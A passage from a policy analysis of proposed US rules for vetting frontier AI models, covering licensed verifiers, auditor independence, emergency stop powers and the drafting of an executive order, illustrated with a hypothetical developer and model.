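The review under Executive Order 14409 depends on a different agency, the NSA, whose director helps set the secret benchmark and decides which models pass it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process has both the knowledge and the access to catch a mistake. If the NSA set an easy task as its threshold, or ran a good task badly, it would be responsible for finding its own error.

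The federation proposes using federally funded research and development centres, which universities, nonprofits or companies run under long-term agreements with government agencies. The article names four candidates, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They have worked on AI and cybersecurity, already have secure buildings, and know the agencies that the order puts in charge. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on fees from AI developers. The Defense Department would designate qualified centres as assessors to test the models, but agencies with security clearances would still decide. The proposal is based on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a product and officials authorise it.

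The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A water company that wants early access to Heron currently cannot tell whether it qualifies.

The research centres would be independent of Larkfield, but less so of the NSA. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays them. A centre might hesitate to tell its main customer that a benchmark is poor. Choosing a centre with another sponsor would reduce this problem. The Energy Department's national laboratories are in the same legal category, and some also have biological and nuclear expertise. Even then, the NSA could overrule an assessor in secret, unless the rules required it to record its reasons and send them to a body such as a congressional committee.

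An extra assessor would also take up part of a 30-day review. The federation considers the added time and cost manageable because the contracts, buildings and staff already exist.

### How a verifier would get and lose a licence

The FRONTIER Act would pass much of the work to private firms. The bill published by the U.S. House of Representatives gives the Under Secretary for AI Security 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. The rules must cover conflicts of interest and require each IVO to disclose its funding sources.

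1. **The plan.** Tessel describes the benchmarks and methods it would use to judge a developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards. It explains how it would prescribe corrections and check them, and how its methods would keep up with the technology. It also lists its subcontractors and the technical qualifications of everyone who would do the assessing.
2. **Independence.** Tessel has to demonstrate its independence from "the artificial intelligence industry", which is a wider test than independence from one client. It must also audit its own staff and leadership for ties to the industry.
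3. **Expert panels.** The Under Secretary can form panels on particular catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, to advise on granting and revoking licences. The panels only advise.
4. **The finding.** To license Tessel, the Under Secretary must find that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

Under the definition of "acceptable", a developer passes if its safeguards are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose Tessel expected Heron to bring $50 billion in benefits and saw a 1 per cent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss would be $10 billion, so on a literal reading Heron would pass. Tessel would therefore need people who can forecast the value of faster drug research as well as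 people who can test for dangerous skills. Nobody has a reliable method for forecasting either the benefits or the chance of disaster, and raising the assumed chance from 1 to 6 per cent would reverse the result.

After hiring Tessel, Larkfield would have to give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. Larkfield could impose only narrow security rules, and Tessel would have to describe in its report any material limit on what it saw. Tessel would send each report to the Under Secretary and Larkfield at the same time, so Larkfield would have no official chance to negotiate the wording first. Tessel could subcontract parts of the work, such as the biology, to a specialist laboratory, but would remain responsible for the result.

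The Under Secretary would have to revoke Tessel's licence on any of these findings:

- its plan was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- it departed from the plan so far that it could not do its job properly;
- a change compromised its independence from the industry;
- models it had verified fell short of the acceptable level;
- new technology had made its methods obsolete;
- it had broken its other duties under the Act.

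If a model Tessel had verified fell short, Tessel could defend itself by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that Larkfield had failed to make it. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems in writing. It may also tempt them to protect themselves with long lists of recommendations, in which the serious ones are hard to find.

The threat of losing its licence is almost the only thing that deters a verifier from careless work, because the bill protects verifiers from most lawsuits. If Tessel approved Heron and a catastrophe followed, victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that had followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Without this protection, few firms would want to verify a frontier model, since one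 mistake could bring claims for billions of dollars. But the protection also removes a pressure that financial auditors normally face, and the threat of losing a licence is strong only if the government can withdraw it without too much disruption. With two verifiers in the market, closing one would leave half the clients without an assessor.

The bill is also less strict about a verifier's pay than about an ordinary auditor's. Under section 4, the auditor who checks each year whether a large developer follows its own framework needs no licence, but neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the findings. Section 5, which covers IVOs, has no such rule on payment. The Under Secretary could add one through the conflict-of-interest regulations, but repeating the section 4 wording in section 5 would be safer.

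Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, expects competition to improve the quality of the work. He traces the bill's approach to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which the government sets goals and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to meet them. King argues that developers will avoid verifiers known to be slow or incompetent, and that former AI company engineers, insurance specialists and staff from national testing institutes will set up firms.

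A developer might equally avoid a verifier known to be strict. Competition improves a service when the buyer wants it to be good, but Larkfield, the buyer here, may not want the rigorous inspection that the public wants. The small number of possible clients adds to the pressure on verifiers to be lenient. If five companies were large enough to need an IVO, Tessel would lose a fifth of its possible market by losing Larkfield. Under section 7, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on how many IVOs exist, how much work they can take on and how independent they are. Its reports would reveal if developers had too much influence over IVOs, but only after that influence had compromised assessments for a year or more.

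The system would also take a long time to start. If Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late December. Developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the first licence went to a firm with room for clients. If that licence came in April 2028, the duty would begin in April 2029. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security + Technology, examines a similar proposal from OpenAI. Khan doubts that a real pool of qualified auditors exists yet, and asks why the government should build a private industry to examine about five companies. Outside assessors make sense when there is too much work for officials. With so few developers, government testers might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent.

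### Evaluators that answer to their client

Testing would start sooner under Anthropic's draft bill because evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The FRONTIER Act sets a similar deadline for IVOs, so the main difference is that Anthropic's draft would let Tessel start work as soon as it registered, before any official had examined its methods. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

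The White House accord requires even less, since it sets no standards for its auditors. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

A ban on paying for good results addresses bribery, but most of the pressure on testers comes from the hope of another contract. The best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee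 from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. Smokestack readings are also easier to repeat than a judgement about an AI company's governance. But the reform's methods are not specific to pollution. The Commerce Department could assign licensed verifiers to developers at random, collect a standard fee, and have CAISI repeat a sample of the tests. Khan likewise suggests rotating auditors and having someone other than the developer select them. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would protect much better against lenient auditors if developers could not choose their own.

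### The knowledge needed to design a regime

The people who design a review need a wider range of knowledge than the people who carry it out. Someone can run a hacking test well without knowing whether a successful hack should delay a launch, but the designers have to settle that question and many others.

| Knowledge | A decision that depends on it | Who mainly has it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation science | Which tests define the threshold, and how many attempts are enough | AI companies, UK AISI and a few specialist groups |
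| Hacking and biology | Which skills would really help an attacker | AI and security companies, intelligence agencies, government and university laboratories |
| Information security | How reviewers can hold a model without exposing it to theft | AI companies and intelligence agencies |
| Administrative law | Which deadlines, reasons and appeals would survive in court | Government lawyers, law firms and universities |
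| Economics of auditing | Who should choose, pay and punish an evaluator | Financial regulators and universities |
| How harm reaches people | Which failures would hurt someone, and how quickly | Hospitals, utilities, local services and the people who rely on them |

AI companies have the greatest advantage in evaluation science, because their staff have worked with models that nobody else has seen. They also know best how to protect a model's weights. They have no special knowledge of administrative law or auditing, and they know less than a hospital does about what happens on a ward when the computers fail. A government that relies on them to design its whole vetting system will therefore get good advice on evaluation and security, but less expert advice on the other parts, where the companies also have an interest in the outcome.

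Khan argues that whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous, even if a neutral legislature wrote the law. Suppose Larkfield's engineers persuaded CAISI to count a model's hacking skills as dangerous only if it can carry out an attack entirely on its own. Heron could then help a criminal with nine of an attack's ten steps and stay below the threshold, without any change to the statute. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the companies' help, but she would have it publish its methods, get independent experts to check them, and keep the final say over them.

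Governments can get this expertise in several ways, most obviously by hiring people, but they pay poorly by the industry's standards. IFP bases its cost estimates on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and says that senior researchers would need special arrangements for higher pay. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that testers could easily earn more in private companies. He wants them to come for "tours of duty". The EU's rigid salary scales cause the same difficulty, according to Dagens PS. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the office had recruited good specialists, including one from Google and one from UK AISI, but that the posts of safety chief and lead scientific adviser were vacant. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead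 scientific adviser.

Pay is not the only factor in recruitment. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. AISI has senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its interim director was the chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. They bring experience that a testing body lacks, but some will also expect to return to industry and may not want to offend a future employer. Khan considers this movement between industry and government almost unavoidable, and recommends that staff stay out of cases involving their former companies and wait before joining a firm they have tested.

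Governments can also borrow staff. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites outside experts to join as guest researchers as well as employees, and IFP mentions temporary assignments from other agencies. IFP regards these loans as stopgaps that could not staff even a small version of the centre. Someone on loan for a year can contribute a good test but will probably leave before it needs updating.

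Classified work requires security clearances, which add delay. CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency that helps run the June order's review, had about 250 prospective employees waiting for clearance in September, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. It had lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of Trump's second term. The clearance requirement also limits whom officials can consult, because a university biologist or hospital technician without clearance cannot comment on a classified benchmark.

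Fees could pay for much of this. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a fee, but only enough to run the register of companies. If the five largest developers split the cost of IFP's $84 million version of CAISI equally, each would pay $16.8 million a year. That would be about half a per cent of yearly AI spending for a company that only just met the bill's spending test for "very large" developers. The industry would then be funding the testers, but because the fee would be compulsory, a company could not withhold it over a result it disliked.

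### Aircraft certification as a precedent

Khan notes that Anthropic has proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety in the US. The FAA is also a useful precedent because it has long relied on manufacturers' own experts. Under a programme it created in 2005, a manufacturer can appoint employees to check its designs on the FAA's behalf while still paying them. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 people at the company did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do everything itself.

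Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led a program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. In 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to judge independently whether Boeing's certification plans for it were adequate.

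The House transportation committee's final report on the 737 MAX (2020) found that Boeing had not told the FAA about a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, and called the outcome catastrophic. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents authorized to act for the FAA perceived potential undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had in some cases overruled their own specialists at Boeing's urging, so having independent experts was not enough.

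Not everyone blamed delegation for the crashes. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary judged in January 2020 that the system was effective and should be improved rather than replaced. American airlines had a very good safety record under it. In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the employees whom manufacturers choose for delegated work, protected those employees from interference, and limited what the FAA could delegate before reviewing critical design features itself.

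The precedent applies most directly to the internal teams that the White House accord requires, since their members also work for the company they check. It applies less to IVOs, which would have to be independent of the whole industry, though a verifier with one large client might feel similar pressure. The accord is in one way weaker than the system that failed, because Larkfield could launch Heron whatever its internal team thought, whereas an airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it.

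The strongest reason for delegation in aviation also doesn't apply to AI testing. The FAA would need thousands of people to inspect every part of every aircraft, while IFP estimates that a fully equipped CAISI would cost less than a twentieth of the FAA's $1.8 billion. Larkfield's employees would also have to help decide the standard, whereas Boeing's could check most parts against written standards that regulators had refined over decades of accident investigations.

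AI also changes much faster than aircraft do. The FAA took five years to certify the 737 MAX, from Boeing's application in 2012 to approval in 2017, and still failed to grasp the importance of a change to one program. Larkfield, with six releases a year, might make a comparable change to Heron every couple of months.

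## What follows a bad result

In mid-February, two weeks before Heron's launch, the reviewers report that the model can break into well-defended networks and that a skilled user can get past its safeguards in an afternoon. These findings could lead to five broad outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens to Heron | Who can bring it about in the US today |
|---|---|---|
| Release | It goes on sale unchanged on 1 March | Larkfield |
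| Release with conditions | It goes on sale with a stronger filter or without a risky feature | Larkfield, perhaps after talks with officials |
| Limited access | Only approved banks, hospitals or security firms get it | Larkfield, perhaps at the government's request |
| Delay | Larkfield waits until reviewers have tested a repair | Larkfield, perhaps at the government's request |
| Suspension | Larkfield withdraws it or stops using it | Larkfield, or the Commerce Department through a disputed use of export controls |

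Several bills and drafts would replace this mixture of requests and improvised orders with a defined power to stop a model. They differ on how much danger should be required to use that power and who should judge the danger.

### The emergency order in the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover the whole model or only certain users, purposes or means of access, and it could make permission conditional on particular safeguards. For example, the Secretary could let hospitals keep using Heron while barring the public, or allow a launch only with a better filter.

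The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Larkfield would first get notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the Secretary explained in writing that the danger left no time. If the order reached Larkfield on 1 March, the company could ask for a hearing until 11 March. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary appoints, would have 30 days from the request to hold the hearing and decide. The government would have to show Larkfield the information it relied on and demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The provisional order would lapse on 15 April, or a week after the hearing decision if that came sooner.

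To keep Heron off the market for longer, the Secretary would have to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed, with a written statement of the facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it repeatedly but would need a new finding each time. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. Larkfield could apply to have the order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

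Larkfield could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, a test that usually favours the agency. Except on constitutional grounds, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse instead, no court would ever decide whether the facts had justified it. The June suspension of Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks, so a similar suspension under this bill could end without a judge examining the evidence.

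The bill includes some protections against abuse. The Secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days, and could not issue a second provisional order restricting the same activity unless the facts had materially changed. Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still restrict a model on other grounds, such as a foreign military's access to it. If they gave no reasons, a developer might struggle to show which ground they were really using.

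### Stop powers in other bills and in Europe

According to CNA, Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The list omits chemical and nuclear weapons, which the FRONTIER Act covers.

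Commerce would also have to prove a demanding case. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Nathan Calvin, a critic who read the draft. Calvin objects that Commerce would have to explain why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the court would give Commerce's judgement no deference and would have to consider the harm to the developer.

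Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, accepts that the threshold for using the power must not be so high that nobody ever uses it (quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He also wrote that Anthropic's draft bill would not replace export controls or other national security powers. CNA, however, reports that the bill would prohibit every other federal agency from suspending a model. Both could be true if the prohibition, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, applied only to suspensions for catastrophic risk.

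OpenAI's June blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but "not to approve or block deployments", as quoted by longform.social. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could launch anyway. Khan concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. A developer that ignored a bad result would mainly risk lawsuits, since OpenAI proposes no blanket protection from liability for severe harms. However, Khan notes that the blueprint doesn't turn this principle into a workable standard. OpenAI's *AI policy window* goes further and calls for "shared safety bars" that would determine when development should slow or stop, but it still presents the blueprint as the path to a federal law.

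The AI Kill Switch Act deals with accidents rather than test results. The Homeland Security Secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown after a "covered incident", which, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, includes a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. These thresholds are far lower than the FRONTIER Act's, but the incident must already have happened outside structured testing, so a disastrous test of Heron in February would not let the department act. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, according to Broadband Breakfast. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports a penalty of up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order.

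The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would make testing a condition of release. A developer could not deploy an advanced AI system unless it took part in an Energy Department testing programme and handed over the code, training data or weights that the department requested. Each day of violation would cost at least $1 million. The department would write a formal report on the results, but the bill sets no pass mark, so Larkfield could launch Heron even after a terrible report. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analysis that supports the bill, describes it as a duty to disclose information before deployment. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing a test, so an energy secretary who wanted to hold Heron back could keep asking for more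 material.

Even without an emergency, the European Commission can use Article 93 of the EU AI Act to request that a provider meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider that refuses. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 does not repeat this condition for a withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate".

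Before acting, the Commission can hold talks with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding. The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond to a proposed measure, and it can go to the EU courts afterwards, where it could dispute how the Commission interprets the provider's duties. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that neither the Commission's guidelines nor the code of practice binds judges, although together they are the most authoritative interpretation until a court rules.

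| Instrument | Trigger | Evidence required | Who decides | Time limits | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | Commerce Secretary | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Hearing at Commerce; court after a final order |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage from a listed cause | Detailed case, without deference to Commerce | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Presumably set by the judge | Presumably to a higher court |
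| OpenAI's blueprint | None; CAISI can only recommend changes | None | Developer | Developer may release after CAISI's deadline | No stop decision to appeal |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control or serious harm | Determination that an incident has occurred | Homeland Security Secretary | Company reports within 15 days | Presumably ordinary court review |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Release without taking part in testing | Proof of non-participation | Ban is automatic; Energy Department runs the tests | None for completing a test | No special procedure |
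| EU AI Act | Breach of duties or systemic risk | "Serious and substantiated concern" for risk measures | European Commission | No fixed limit on a restriction | EU courts |

### When a delay is worth its cost

The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Because this test covers the model as a whole, a very useful model could pass despite a dangerous flaw that would be easy to fix. Deciding whether to delay a release requires a narrower comparison between the losses from waiting and the harm that waiting would prevent.

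Suppose that repairing Heron's safeguards would delay the launch by a month and cost $200 million, and that the repair would prevent a cyberattack causing $10 billion in damage. If *p* is the chance of that attack without the repair, the delay pays when:

p × $10 billion > $200 million, so p > 2 per cent

At a 5 per cent chance, the expected damage is $500 million, and waiting saves $300 million on average. But if Heron's expected benefits were $50 billion, it would easily pass the FRONTIER Act's test without repair. A verifier who applied only that test would overlook a delay that is well worth its cost.

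The break-even point also depends on how well the repair works. If the repair had only an even chance of preventing the attack, the chance of an attack would have to exceed 4 per cent to justify the delay. For a harm of $1 billion, the smallest that the Act treats as catastrophic, even a perfect repair would justify the delay only above 20 per cent. Larkfield might calculate differently because other people would suffer most of the damage. If it expected to pay a quarter of the $10 billion, a $200 million delay would save it money only above 8 per cent, so between 2 and 8 per cent launching would benefit the company but harm the public.

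Nobody can say whether the true chance is 1 per cent or 5. An official might start with three guesses: a 50 per cent chance that a capable group tries the attack, a 20 per cent chance that it gets past Heron's safeguards, and a 20 per cent chance that the victims' defences then fail. Multiplying these gives 2 per cent. If each true figure were double the guess, the result would be 16 per cent and the expected damage $1.6 billion. If each were half the guess, the result would be 0.25 per cent and the expected damage $25 million. The delay would clearly be worth its cost in the first case but not in the second.

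Testing Heron mostly improves the second guess, because reviewers can measure how long experts take to defeat the safeguards. The first guess depends on intelligence about attackers, and the third depends on the state of thousands of outside networks. Officials can still use the calculation to see which assumption would change their decision. But it would be a poor basis for a legal rule such as "delay above 2 per cent", since either side could adjust a guess to get the answer it wanted.

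### What happens when time runs out

Officials will often still be unsure about a model when its review ends, so the law's default will often decide whether it is released. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the default is release. The deadline would give CAISI a reason to work quickly and would stop officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, since inaction is harder to challenge than a written refusal. It would also keep developers from losing money because the government is short of staff. If a missed deadline delayed Larkfield by a month and cost it $200 million, that loss would be more than twice the $84 million a year that IFP would spend on a fully equipped CAISI.

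But a developer that can release its model once the review deadline passes has a reason to stall. Larkfield could delay giving reviewers proper access until the 20th day of a 30-day review, then launch when they failed to finish. The models that need the longest review would also be the most likely to be released without a full one, because unexpected abilities take longer to test than familiar ones.

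A ban on release until reviewers finish would remove the developer's reason to stall, but it would give any official who wanted to favour a competitor a reason to delay the review. A staff shortage at CAISI would also delay new models across the country.

Most of the stalling problem would disappear if the deadline clock started when reviewers got full access rather than when the company applied. The agency could have one extension if it explained in writing what it still needed to test. After that, release is the better default for a model that stays on the company's servers, as long as someone has the power to suspend it later. For open weights, which nobody can recall, the default should be to wait.

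### Whether an agency or a court should decide

Anthropic proposes a court because it thinks the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse. That worry is reasonable after the June export-control order. According to thezvi, Charlie Bullock prefers the FRONTIER Act overall but concedes that its emergency power is among the provisions a hostile president could most easily misuse. A judge would have no part in choosing which companies the government favoured, and would hear both sides before a long suspension.

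American judges can act quickly, although the usual objection is that courts are too slow. Cimino compares Anthropic's proposal to the law on urgent dangers at work, which, as thezvi acknowledges, lets the government get a temporary restraining order without notifying the employer. thezvi still argues that a dangerous model should come down first, with the legal argument afterwards, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. The burden of proof that Anthropic's draft puts on Commerce is a more serious problem than speed, because a judge could hear the case within hours and still refuse to act if the department could not rule out every alternative.

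Judges have little experience of assessing AI models, and would depend on experts from the department and the developer. Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator Larkfield chose would be a main source of evidence about Heron. If that evaluator was lenient, the department might have no evidence to show the court.

One option in the advanced AI framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June is a good compromise. A temporary measure against an imminent danger would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The FRONTIER Act could adopt this by requiring the Secretary to take each provisional order to a judge within, say, 14 days. The Secretary could still stop Heron on the day of the discovery. A judge would examine the evidence while the order was in force, and a suspension based on weak evidence would end a month before the bill's 45 days were up.

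The choice also matters to states because general state law may already let them ask a court to stop a dangerous activity. thezvi reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards are in place. According to Calvin, Anthropic's draft appears to prevent states from suspending a model even to protect their residents from an imminent catastrophe. In that case, no one else could suspend the model if Commerce declined to.

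### Imminent danger or earlier correction

Requiring danger to be imminent reserves the strongest power for emergencies. It stops officials from using a vague future risk to control what a company builds, and gives the company some idea of when they can intervene. Officials can also more easily persuade a court and the public that a model should go offline when the danger is specific and close.

The FRONTIER Act defines "imminent catastrophic risk" more broadly than the term suggests. It means a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is itself a "foreseeable and material risk" of a disaster. Read literally, the definition covers a present risk of a distant disaster. If Heron could help someone build a biological weapon over the next two years, the risk would arguably exist on the day of release. But a court might prefer the ordinary meaning of "imminent" and require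 the harm itself to be near. Congress would do better to settle this in the text before an emergency arises.

On the narrower reading, the Commerce Secretary could not use section 8 to hold back a model that fails its assessment unless the danger is imminent. Suppose Tessel, Larkfield's verifier, reports on 1 February that Heron's biology filter is inadequate and recommends a new one. Larkfield has until 15 February to describe what it will do. Tessel then has a week to judge whether that is enough, and Larkfield must send Tessel's opinion to the Under Secretary by 3 March. But Heron can launch on 1 March, two days before that deadline. Larkfield would face penalties for not filing its response, but the bill has no express penalty for rejecting Tessel's recommendation. The Under Secretary must write rules on when correction is mandatory, but the bill's list of penalties doesn't cover breaches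 of those rules.

Correcting a model earlier would usually be less disruptive as well. Adding a new filter in February might delay Larkfield by a few weeks, while a shutdown in June would cut off everyone who relied on the model. The objection is that "inadequate safeguards" could cover almost any model, since testers find ways past the safeguards of every system they study. An agency with a broad power to correct models could end up permanently supervising product design.

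Anthropic's June framework suggests a way to limit that power. An agency could stop a company from deploying further models if the company had skipped a required evaluation, or if its evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access. Officials can check for these failures without having to predict a catastrophe. Europe's law adds a middle step by letting regulators order a company to reduce a risk when an evaluation raises serious concern. A sensible American law could combine these approaches, requiring modest proof to order a company to finish a test or repair a filter, and much stronger proof to order a shutdown.

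### Written decisions and the customers who rely on a model

A written decision helps even a developer that never goes to court. If officials only telephone Larkfield and ask it to wait, it may not know whether to improve the filter, retrain Heron or lobby the White House. Under the FRONTIER Act's requirement to name the danger and the conditions for lifting an order, its engineers would know what to fix. Advance notice may make an order unnecessary, because Larkfield might fix a flaw within days of hearing about it. The possibility of an appeal also gives officials a reason to check their evidence, since they may have to defend it to someone outside the department.

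The main objection to publishing the reasons for an order is that an account of how Heron's safeguards fail could guide attackers, and the evidence may come from intelligence sources. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary remove sensitive details from published orders and send Congress a classified annex. But the Secretary would be required to publish only final orders, their renewals and decisions to lift an order, so the public might never see the reasons for a 45-day suspension that never led to a final order.

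Customers need an explanation too, because they may lose a model through no fault of their own. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order against Heron would normally also cover versions that customers had fine-tuned and later models trained largely on Heron's answers. A hospital that had built its own system on Heron could lose that system the same day. Only Larkfield could ask the department for a hearing or apply to have the order lifted.

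This dependence makes suspension harder to justify after release. If withdrawing Heron cost its customers $300 million on top of Larkfield's $200 million, suspension would break even at a 5 per cent chance of a $10 billion attack, up from 2 per cent. Officials with the same evidence might reasonably delay a model in February and leave it running in June. If hospitals and power companies had no substitute, officials might also hesitate in June when they should act.

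Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act expect shutdown controls to make customers more willing to rely on AI. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares these controls to the brakes that let cars go fast. But a bank also wants to know that its payments will continue if the AI is shut down. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) addresses this by including switching to a backup system or an earlier version among the possible measures. It also mentions the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

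Customers can prepare for part of this themselves. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) advises companies that depend on AI to discuss safety testing, incident reporting and security with their suppliers. A hospital could also ask Larkfield to keep the previous version of Heron available and to promise notice of any withdrawal. The hospital would still have to test its own systems on the older version beforehand, because an untested fallback may fail when it is needed.

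## How AI companies take part in writing the rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have each proposed what should happen when a model proves dangerous, and each would have to obey any law Congress based on its proposal. AI companies also influence vetting rules in less visible ways. Officials consult them privately while drafting the rules, and their engineers work with government testers, as OpenAI's did in Washington. The companies also pay lobbyists to meet lawmakers, and some fund groups that spend money on elections.

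Companies also adopt practices that lawmakers later write into law. Several large developers published frameworks for managing severe risks before any law required them to. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state laws and bills, including those of California, New York and Illinois, focus on such frameworks and are inspiring work on a possible federal bill. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025. A company that already has a framework has to do little more to comply with a law that requires one.

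Some of these methods leave much better evidence than others. Anyone can compare a published proposal with the law that follows it, but the only evidence of a telephone call to the president is the accounts of people who have a stake in how the call is perceived. The history of Executive Order 14409 involves both leaked drafts and telephone calls.

### The drafting of Executive Order 14409

At the end of April 2026, White House officials told executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about several plans for AI oversight, including a government review of new models, according to a New York Times report summarised in Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026). Freifeld, Rozen and Renshaw reported for Reuters that four officials led the work on the order over about a month, with input from AI companies. The four were White House chief of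 staff Susie Wiles, her deputy Walker Barrett, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross.

The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Gold and Holmes' *White House postpones executive order on AI* reports that some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days. Industry advocates told Reuters they wanted CAISI, which already tested their models, to play a leading role. The draft instead put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge. One industry source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) could not see what expertise the Treasury had. The source also said there were questions about whether a company could still give its model to allied governments to test during the 90 days.

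The companies wanted different things. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the voluntary system. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last minute calls* reports that Chris Lehane, who leads OpenAI's lobbying, broadly supported the draft.

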